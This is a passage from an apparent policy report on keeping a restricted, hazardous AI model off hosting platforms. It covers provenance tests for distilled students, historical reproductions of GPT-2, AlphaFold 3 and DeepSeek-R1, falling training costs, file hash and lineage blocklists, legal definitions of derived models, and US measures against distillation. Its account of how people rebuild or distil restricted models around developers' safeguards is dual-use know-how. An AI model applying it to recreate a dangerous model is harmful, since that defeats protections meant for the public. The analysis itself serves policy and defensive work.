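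A tester could still use the logs to decide where to look. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, a tester could compare Qwen 3.7 with an older Qwen model and see which candidate teacher best explains the change. The older model would have to predate Qwen 3.5, since Anthropic believes that all three recent versions learned from Claude. The tester would also need Claude's full reasoning, because Rawat and colleagues' test failed without it. Customers see summaries of Claude's reasoning, so Anthropic could run the test properly but an independent tester probably couldn't. Watermarks are unlikely to help with text collected before August 2026, when Anthropic's obligation to add them began.

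When the teacher is an open model such as P, the developer usually has no logs, because anyone who downloads P can generate millions of answers on their own machines. A cloud provider that runs P for its customers may keep records, but only for its own service. However, a host testing a suspected student of P could run P itself and see all of its reasoning and probabilities, which makes the behavioural tests easier. Rawat and colleagues' test would also require an earlier version of the upload, which an anonymous uploader could decline to provide.

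## Rebuilding a restricted model from public data and code

A student model carries traces of its teacher, but a reproduction has no teacher and contains nothing that came from P.

The builder needs a published method, training data, computing power and know-how. Research papers often describe the method, including the model's architecture, size and training procedure. Much of the data can come from the public web or scientific databases. The builder can rent computing power or persuade someone to donate it. Know-how is harder to get, because papers rarely record every choice, such as how the developers cleaned their data or handled training failures.

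Provenance tests correctly classify the finished model as unrelated to P. Any resemblance comes from similar public training text, which many harmless models share.

How much rebuilding a restricted model matters to a host depends on how often people succeed, how long they take and how closely the rebuilt model matches the original.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version has about 1.5 billion weights, which was large for the time. OpenAI published a paper on the method and released the smallest version, with 124 million weights, but held back the larger ones along with the training data and code. According to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019), OpenAI feared that people would use the model to generate fake news. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August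 and the full model on 5 November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that this schedule gave it time to study each model before releasing a larger one.

By early June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800. The computing was worth far more, but Google gave him free use of its specialised TPU chips through a programme for researchers. Training took about a week. Leahy had never worked with TPUs or this type of model before.

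He had to guess at much of what the paper left out. He didn't know how OpenAI had varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, or how it had joined separate documents together. He collected his own web pages, and he used a different training algorithm because OpenAI's needed more memory than he had.

Leahy first assumed that his model matched GPT-2, since he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the paper closely. He had also let some of his test data mix with his training data, which inflates test scores. OpenAI then helped him test the model properly, and he published the results in an *Addendum*. The scores are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if 20 tokens were equally likely.

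| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last words of passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (newspaper articles) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy judged his model's writing to be no more dangerous than that of OpenAI's smallest release. He decided not to publish the model, partly because somebody could start from his weights, correct his mistakes and produce a stronger model with much less computing. A provenance test would have traced that stronger model to Leahy's and found no link to GPT-2.

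Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came much closer. They released OpenGPT-2, also with 1.5 billion weights, in August 2019, according to Wikipedia's article *GPT 2*. Google again provided the computing for the training run, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. Neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the public code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings.

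The students had to guess how OpenAI had prepared its data. OpenAI had disclosed that it gathered web pages linked from popular Reddit posts, but it gave few details of how it cleaned them, and the students tried unsuccessfully to ask. The students discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens, but a sample OpenAI later released contained documents of 40 to 1,024 tokens, so the two collections differed. They still report that their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They also published their collection, so later builders could skip that part of the work.

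In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model more than five times that size. Some developers, including Hugging Face, had chosen to keep their larger models private. The delay before a full-size copy appeared was therefore partly due to the builders' restraint, which hosts couldn't expect from someone rebuilding a model to misuse it.

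Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He had just published a replication, OpenGPT-2, so he was defending his own decision, but the dates support what he said about replication. If hosts had banned GPT-2's full weights and every model derived from them, OpenGPT-2 would have passed the check more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

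### AlphaFold 3 in 2024

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, which helps scientists design drugs. DeepMind restricted it mainly for commercial reasons. When the company announced the model in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website with a daily limit. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that the published paper gave too little detail, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

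DeepMind released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use. Tom (2024) wrote on a University of California, San Francisco mailing list that applicants for the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. DeepMind can refuse anyone, and those it approves may not fine-tune or distil the model.

The AlphaFold 3 paper came with a long technical supplement on the model's architecture and training, and the experimentally determined structures used in training were public in the Protein Data Bank. This was enough for several teams to start building their own versions. The company Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and a group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November. Two graduate students led the development of Boltz-1, according to MIT (2024).

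Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, started by rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from its supplement. They trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank up to DeepMind's cut-off date, and added about 270,000 structures from a public collection assembled by OpenFold, an earlier reproduction project. They then tried to improve the model by reordering some of the calculations, correcting what they considered a flaw in how it refines a structure, and separately training the component that estimates how reliable each prediction is.

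Boltz-1 needed about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time. Wohlwend and colleagues at MIT trained it for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 8.7 million examples. AlphaFold 3 trained for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, or about 38 million. The MIT group attributes part of the reduction to its own changes.

Wohlwend and colleagues found Boltz-1 and AlphaFold 3 about equally accurate on 541 recent structures and 66 from a prediction contest. AlphaFold 3 scored slightly higher on one overall measure, which they attribute to its extra training data for RNA and DNA, and Boltz-1 scored higher on another. After they added a physics-based correction, 97% of Boltz-1's predictions passed checks for impossible shapes, such as overlapping molecules, compared with about 58% of AlphaFold 3's. All of these comparisons come from Boltz-1's own developers.

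Later tests found a weakness in the reproductions that their average scores hid. An antibody works by binding to a particular target, its antigen, and AlphaFold 3 is unusually good at predicting how the two fit together. *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 predicted many of these pairs almost perfectly where other methods failed, and that it did better when its training data contained a similar pair. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, a 2026 review, gives AlphaFold 3's success rate on one benchmark as 47.9%, well ahead of the other models. Even Boltz-2, a stronger successor from June 2025, is still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3, according to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*. A reproduction can match the original on average and still lack a particular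 skill, so if P were dangerous because of one such skill, a good average score would not show that its reproduction was dangerous too.

The most thorough reproduction of AlphaFold 3 has also been the slowest and most expensive. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a professor at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold, which pharmaceutical companies support because they don't want to depend on Google. OpenFold released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025, 17 months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3. Its business development manager told Understanding AI that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi estimated that about $15 million of that went to creating the dataset. DeepMind had added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2 predictions to its training set, and OpenFold had to generate its own equivalent. AlphaFold 2's weights are public, so this step distils an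 unrestricted model to rebuild a restricted one.

The Hugging Face repository *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* now offers seven openly licensed models that people can download as substitutes for AlphaFold 3, including Boltz-2, Chai-1 and OpenFold3. Its maker states that it does not and will not include AlphaFold 3's own weights, because DeepMind requires people to request them.

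### DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, so nobody had to rebuild the model to use it. Researchers wanted to repeat the training because R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1. DeepSeek's paper named the reinforcement-learning algorithm, described how the training rewarded correct answers and gave the order of the training stages, but DeepSeek did not publish the training data or the code.

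Hugging Face began the Open R1 project in the same month to fill those gaps. Much of what the project released was R1's answers to mathematics and programming problems, and smaller models trained on those answers. Training on another model's answers is distillation, which was the much easier route while people could query R1.

*DAPO* (2025) describes how a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University repeated the reinforcement-learning stage itself. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that DeepSeek had also used for a smaller experiment, and tested the result on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students. With a plain version of the algorithm that DeepSeek had named, the model scored about 30%. After the team made several changes, it scored 50%, with about half the training steps DeepSeek had used to reach 47% from the same starting model. The 20-point gap between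 the plain and final versions gives an idea of how much know-how DeepSeek's published description left out.

DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reasoning stage at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the final training run of its base model. Somebody who starts with a good open base model can avoid the larger expense. The ByteDance model was built this way, so it is only a partial reproduction and belongs to Qwen's lineage, as does the Shanghai model trained on o1's answers.

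### How fast the computing bill falls

OpenGPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train, which many organisations could afford. Training a leading model today costs far more, so most groups that know how to rebuild one have to wait until training becomes cheaper.

Matching GPT-2 now costs far less than training the original did. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used eight Nvidia H100 chips for about three hours to train a model that outperformed it. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), he put the cost at about $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. That is a fall of about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5x a year.

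The $43,000 is an estimate that Karpathy calculated in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* from the number of chips, the hours and the hourly price, citing a 2019 Reddit thread and a model's documentation. He compared the two models by one combined score over 22 tests, so they may differ in other ways. Because he measured cost in dollars, the 2.5x reflects both better training methods and cheaper chips.

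Better methods seem to account for most of the recent gains. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* analysed a public contest, running since 2024, to train a GPT-2-type model as quickly as possible. Nearly all the improvement came from needing fewer calculations. Everything else, such as software that uses the chips more efficiently, made training only about 1.1x faster over the whole period.

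Researchers have also estimated the rate for language models in general, and their answers differ widely. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a reduction of about 3x a year. Its 95% range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Another estimate is about 6x. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16–60x, but described this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

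The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch's 3x figure is based on how well models predict text, while Scher used scores on tests of ability. Test scores also reflect improvements made after the main training run, including training on the outputs of stronger models. Some of the faster rate may therefore be unavailable to a builder who can't train on a stronger model's outputs.

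To see what the rates imply, suppose that P's training run cost $100 million and a group has $2 million to spend, so the run costs 50 times too much. If the computing needed for P's level of ability falls by a factor r each year, the group can afford it after

t = log(50) / log(r)

years. The table gives the wait for this gap and for two others.

| How many times too expensive | At 3x a year | At 6x | At 16x | At 60x |
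|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 50 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The choice of rate affects the wait more than the size of the gap does. A group facing a 1,000-fold gap at 16x a year would catch up sooner than one facing a 50-fold gap at 3x. Cheaper chips or a larger budget would shorten every wait in the table. The waits would be longer if developers kept their efficient methods secret, since the calculation assumes the group has the best methods available. The rates are also for general ability, and an ability that depends on scarce data, such as helping with a biological weapon, might not become cheaper as quickly.

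### How soon an open equivalent appears

A small group may not have to wait until it can afford to rebuild a restricted model, because a richer developer might first release an open model with the same ability. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

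These figures suggest that if P were a leading closed model, an open model of similar general ability would appear within about half a year. A group with a fiftieth of the money would need between one and nearly four years to build its own. Blocking copies of P would not stop the open model, and anyone could then fine-tune it.

The lag is an average over models whose developers were trying to catch up, and some developers may now hold back in dangerous areas. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If other developers of open models did the same, the lag on cyber tasks would grow even if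 the lag on ordinary programming stayed at a few months. But Moonshot's statement concerns only the most advanced abilities, so it would still allow an open model to match an older closed one.

Distillation may also explain part of the short lag. American officials have claimed that Kimi K3 owed its performance to Claude. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for this, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Making closed models harder to distil would widen the lag if the officials are right, but leave it about the same if the researchers are.

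### What slows a builder down

Moonshot's account of how it limited K3.1 Pro suggests what a builder would need for cyber ability. The company says it removed cyber-related data from the training text and cyber tasks from the reinforcement-learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. An environment is a simulated task, such as finding a fault in a program, with an automatic check on the result, and the model practises in it thousands of times. If Moonshot's method worked as described, a team that copied only the published architecture and trained on ordinary code would get a model much weaker at hacking than the best closed models. The announcement included no outside test of Moonshot's claim. Anyone who downloads the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in if they had suitable data and environments.

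Data can be a bottleneck even when the underlying facts are public. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on public structures, but OpenFold still used most of its computing to process such data and generate more. Pharmaceutical companies also hold hundreds of thousands of protein structures that they have never published, and a builder with only public sources couldn't reproduce a model trained on them. For P, the equivalent might be unpublished laboratory results. A model that learned biology from published papers would be easier to rebuild.

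Chips limit the largest training runs. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing on advanced American chips to companies based in China and some other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to GSMinfo's *Ограничения США и защита OpenAI и Anthropic затормозили разработку ИИ-моделей в Китае*, a Russian-language summary of Reuters reporting. The same rules require licences to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in December that some data centres already providing this service must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and that officials will decide case by case.

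The rule is aimed at Chinese companies' access to computing and affects builders of hazardous models only incidentally. It also becomes less of an obstacle as training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing. A run that needs 7,500 H100s today would fit on 750 in about two years if the computing required fell 3x a year, or in ten months if it fell 16x a year.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

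Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that two of China's leading developers faced delays or expected them. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. Moonshot, which has been releasing major models about every six months, expected the interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. The Business Times' version of the story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay to GLM-5.5. The person also said that the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

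If leading developers stall when they lose their teacher models, then matching a closed model from public data alone must be harder than the four-month lag suggests, and measures against distillation would give hosts more time. The report is weak evidence that they do stall for this reason. The claim about GLM-5.5 comes from one unnamed person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. People inside a company that has missed a deadline also have a reason to blame outsiders. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built its previous release, so it would have been slow and expensive to train even with a teacher model.

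Z.ai also kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company claimed that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion weights. If that is true, better methods made up for some of the shortage of chips and teacher models.

After Claude and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot began using models from Google and Meta instead, according to Reuters' source. If so, Moonshot has not yet had to work without a teacher model, and the delays don't show how well it or Z.ai could do with public data alone.

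The two obstacles probably affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation have a nearer-term effect because they disrupt post-training, which refines a finished base model and matters most for the smaller releases between flagships. Limits on computing mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that builds a flagship's basic abilities. On that view, Z.ai could pretrain GLM-5.5 without a teacher model if it had enough chips, but might then struggle to refine it as quickly as before.

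Chinese chips may eventually replace the rented ones. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether the Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

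These companies are also attempting something harder than rebuilding P, because they want to keep up with American models that improve every few months. Someone rebuilding P needs only to reach the level it had when evaluators listed it, and that level stays fixed while training methods improve. The builder could also use any open model as a teacher, avoiding closed developers' safeguards.

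## Listing files, lineages or developers

The closest things the United States now has to a blocklist of AI models are rules that keep DeepSeek's products off government computers. They bind officials and contractors but don't require model hubs to remove anything. Their drafters still had to decide which models count as DeepSeek's, and a host with a blocklist would have to make a similar decision at every upload. How hard that decision is depends on whether the list names files, lineages or developers.

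### Matching files

A host can enforce a list of files by computing the hash of each file as it arrives and checking it against the list. Hugging Face already computes SHA-256 hashes for the large files it stores, so it would only need to add the check. Developers usually split a big model into many files, each with its own hash. The list should include all of these hashes, and a match on any one identifies the upload.

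Almost all false alarms would come from mistakes in compiling the list. A model's repository also holds small files, such as the tokenizer, that thousands of harmless models may share. If the list included one of those files, the host would block every model that used it. An uploader could appeal by saying that the listed file is shared, which the host can check for itself. An uploader who thinks that P isn't dangerous would have to appeal to whoever put P on the list, because the host has only compared two codes.

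Hosts can pass hashes to each other freely, since nobody can rebuild a model from its hash. Large social media companies already share hashes of terrorist images and videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body.

A file list is most useful just after a leak, when nearly everyone is sharing the same files. Hubs offer search, fast servers and tools that run a model with a few clicks, and casual users may give up without them. But the list has to reach hosts quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people download a leaked model from the big hubs 2,000 times a day. They would download it 10,000 times before the hash reached every host if that took five days, compared with about 83 times if it took an hour.

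The list does not stop copies that spread by other routes. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA models, someone posted the weights as a torrent. Torrents let users download pieces of a file directly from each other, so there was no host to refuse the upload.

Honest users also often convert models, for instance to run them on a laptop, so the list gradually stops working even if nobody tries to get around it. A host could add the hashes of popular conversions as it finds them, but it would always miss the newest ones.

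### Checking a million uploads for a listed ancestor

A lineage list would cover those conversions, but the host would have to do much more work. It could start from the parent model the uploader declares, but it would also have to run a provenance test on every upload.

Some methods compare the upload with a stored fingerprint, so the host needn't keep a copy of a model it has banned. A more careful second test may require running P itself. P's developer or a government laboratory could keep P for that purpose, but the host would then depend on their result.

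The main problem, as on the hub of 100,000 models described earlier, is that very few uploads will descend from P. In another invented example, a hub receives one million uploads, of which 100 descend from a listed model. Its test catches 85% of those descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models.

| | Descend from the listed model | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 85 | 9,999 |
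| Passed | 15 | 989,901 |

The test flags 10,084 models and is right about 85 of them, a precision of 0.84%. In general,

precision = r × b / ( r × b + f × (1 − b) )

where r is recall, b is the share of uploads that descend from a listed model and f is the false-positive rate. Here b is 0.0001. Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to about 1%, because nearly all the errors come from the 999,900 unrelated models.

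For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000. Nobody has shown that a provenance test has a rate that low. To be 95% confident of it, a tester would need to try about 35,000 unrelated models without a false positive. Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of Stemma, which compares models by their mistakes, had 672 unrelated pairs.

A longer list produces more false matches. If the host compares each upload with 50 listed models, and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, about 40% of unrelated uploads will match at least one of them. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that resembles one listed model often resembles its relatives too, but the host would still need a much stricter threshold for each comparison.

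A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has a recall of 90% and wrongly confirms 1% of the unrelated models that the first test flagged. About 76 true descendants and 100 unrelated models would remain, for a precision of 43%. But the first test may have flagged some models because they trained on much the same text as P, which could mislead the second test too. If the second test wrongly confirmed 10% of the unrelated models, about 1,000 of them would remain and precision would be 7%.

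The host would therefore have to hear appeals from many people who had done nothing wrong. At half an hour each, reviewing the first test's 10,000 flags would take one person nearly three years. A company that trained its own model can usually produce training logs and copies of the weights saved during training. A hobbyist who merged several downloaded models may have no records and may not know where those models came from. The host could reasonably treat a flag as grounds for asking questions, and remove a model only after a second test or an admission.

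### Legal definitions of a derived model

A test measures how similar two models are, but a rule also has to set how much a listed model must change to count as a different one. Lawmakers have tried several ways of setting this threshold.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost of over $100 million, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill also covered derivatives of these models, which it defined as copies that were unmodified, combined with other software, fine-tuned with a limited amount of computing, or altered after training in some other way. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it.

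A student model isn't a copy of its teacher, so the bill would not have counted it as a derivative. The bill would have covered it only if its own training had cost more than $100 million.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much that was, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for the most capable class of models and a third of 10²³ for others.

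Distillation from text can fall far below those thresholds. The Shanghai researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples drawn from o1's answers. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so if the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 9 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A third of 10²³ is about 3,600 times as many. The rule also compares the modification with Qwen, whose weights the researchers changed, not with o1. A student trained from random weights could count as a new general-purpose model under the Act, but its developer's duties wouldn't depend on which model was the teacher.

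American procurement rules instead restrict models by developer. Section 1532 of the defence budget law for fiscal year 2026 (reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) bans from defence systems any AI "or successor artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies in which High Flyer holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use the banned AI in their work for the defence department.

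The section doesn't define "successor". DeepSeek's next model is clearly one, but it is less clear whether another company's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model is. It is easier to tell whether the ban covers distilled models. DeepSeek has published small models that it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and the ban covers those even though their original weights came from Alibaba and Meta. The ban would not apply if another company had done the same training.

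A Senate bill, S. 765, is narrower still. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer or a company High Flyer owns. It would not clearly cover an agency's use of downloaded DeepSeek weights inside an American company's software.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in an order dated 24 July 2026. It requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports, third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase seems to cover a tool that runs a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. It might also cover a model merely trained on DeepSeek's answers, if "using" includes using the outputs. But the department was worried that data would reach servers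 in China and that the models might contain malware. Such a model wouldn't send data to DeepSeek or run any of its code, which suggests the order wasn't meant to cover it.

Agencies can apply in writing for an exception to the order within 60 days, for example because removal would harm an essential function, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The department must review the order every year. If the 60 days ran from the date of the order, they ended almost a month before the public notice appeared on 19 October, so a software supplier that first learned of the order from the notice couldn't have asked a client agency to apply in time. The law behind the order does let a company named in the order challenge it in a federal appeals court.

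Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is the clearest attempt to include student models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes it as banning defence use of models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The ban extends to "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted model, including through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation.

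| Text | Status | What makes a model a relative | Does it cover another company's student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Being a copy, with limits on later fine-tuning | No |
| EU guidelines | Published in 2025 | Modification, with a new provider above a third of the original computing | Not as a relative of its teacher |
| Section 1532 | Law | DeepSeek or a High Flyer company developed it | No |
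| Homeland Security order | In force | Development "using DeepSeek implementations" | Unclear |
| Senate section 1651 | Proposed | Weights, parameters or training outputs that derive substantially from a restricted model | Yes |

The Senate proposal was not yet law at the beginning of December. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still pressing for additions to the final text.

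### Whether a lineage list should include students

If a lineage list leaves out students, meaning models trained on another model's answers, anyone who can run P can train a student on its answers, and the host has no ground for refusing that student. Including students closes the gap, but the list then also covers models that nobody wanted to ban.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that P was a popular open model before evaluators found its biological abilities. Developers have used its answers to train 20,000 other models, mostly for tasks such as customer service and homework help, and 30 of these can give serious help with a weapon. Under a rule that bans every student of P, a perfect test would correctly flag all 20,000, though only 0.15% of them are dangerous.

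The word "substantially" in the Senate proposal could narrow this, but somebody would have to decide what to measure. One option is the share of the student's training text that came from P. X-Coder, the programming model discussed earlier, learned from problems that o3-mini wrote and solutions from several other models. Its developers could say that no single model supplied most of its training text, even though models wrote much of it. Another option is the share of the student's ability that came from P, which would require training the student again without P's answers and comparing the two versions.

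Violations of a rule based on the share of text would also be hard to prove. Chang and colleagues' watermark test became reliable only when about three-quarters of a student's training examples came from the teacher, so if the legal limit were a quarter, many banned students would go undetected. The host would often have to rely on what developers publish about their training data. The rule would then catch careful developers who document their sources and give others a reason to stop documenting theirs.

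Lawmakers could instead ban training on P's answers after P was listed. That would spare the 20,000 earlier models and make the developer's knowledge part of the offence. A court or regulator can investigate what the developer knew by demanding records, but a host can't do that with an anonymous upload. The host could also ban only those students that are themselves dangerous. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but the host would then be testing capabilities and would hardly need the lineage.

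### Listing developers

With a list of developers, the host doesn't need these tests. It checks who is publishing the model and refuses uploads from a listed company's account. Someone else, usually a government with its own investigators, has already decided which companies belong on the list.

In 2026 the American debate about such lists centred on distillation. In its memo NSTM-4 of 23 April, the White House accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists the memo's four commitments: to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The memo contains no penalties and names no companies to ban. *AI Distillation Attacks*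 (2026), from the AI policy research institute IAPS, criticises the memo for not identifying the legal powers that the government would use, and notes that it accepts ordinary distillation as legitimate.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a week earlier, would create an actual list. It defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, such as their volume, focus on particular abilities, or timing relative to another model's development.

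The bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would assess which foreign organisations had carried out such attacks or sold fraudulent access.
2. It would publish the attackers' names on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
3. Within 210 days, a committee of government agencies would vote on adding some of these companies, and affiliates in which they own at least half, to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American firms need a licence to send goods, software or technology to companies on that list.
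4. The president could also freeze the named companies' property in the United States and prohibit transactions with them, but wouldn't have to.

As introduced, the bill requires the Entity List vote only for companies that officials identify in routine assessments, which cover attacks after the initial assessment is complete. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 would therefore not require a vote, although the Commerce Department could already list the companies responsible under its existing powers. The bill's provision on the public list gives a named company no procedure to contest its inclusion. A company on the Entity List can ask for removal, but the agencies must agree unanimously.

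The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after an amendment that moved most of the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Just Security reported that supporters might add it to the annual defence bill. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law on the last day of 2026, the first assessment wouldn't be due until the end of June 2027. At Moonshot's usual six-month pace, the model that led to a listing might already have a successor.

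### The case for and against sanctions

The administration could act without the bill but has been reluctant. A committee of agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025, but the government held back the announcement to avoid a dispute with Beijing, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese AI companies could face sanctions if the government found they had stolen intellectual property through distillation. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials had still taken no punitive action. Later that month the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, but these were Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre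 company, and six other Southeast Asian firms.

Supporters of listing argue that developers can't stop distillation by themselves. Just Security's analysis, which favours starting with the Entity List, argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation campaigns and lose almost nothing by running them. It describes the optional sanctions as an advantage because the president could offer to withhold them if a company stopped. It also argues that a public assessment would give outsiders better evidence, since most public claims so far come from the companies whose models are targeted.

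The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in general but argues that its definition is too broad, because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which the companies that sell the models write. If two developers sold similar models and only one prohibited training on the outputs, the same conduct could put a foreign company on a government list in one case and be lawful in the other.

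Sanctions would also affect American companies that have done nothing wrong. Many use Chinese open models because the models are cheap and good enough. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service and says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. Just Security acknowledges that sanctions would raise difficult questions for such firms, and that hosting platforms and cloud providers would have to screen their customers. A host might respond by removing every model with any connection to a listed company, since checking each one would cost more than losing it.

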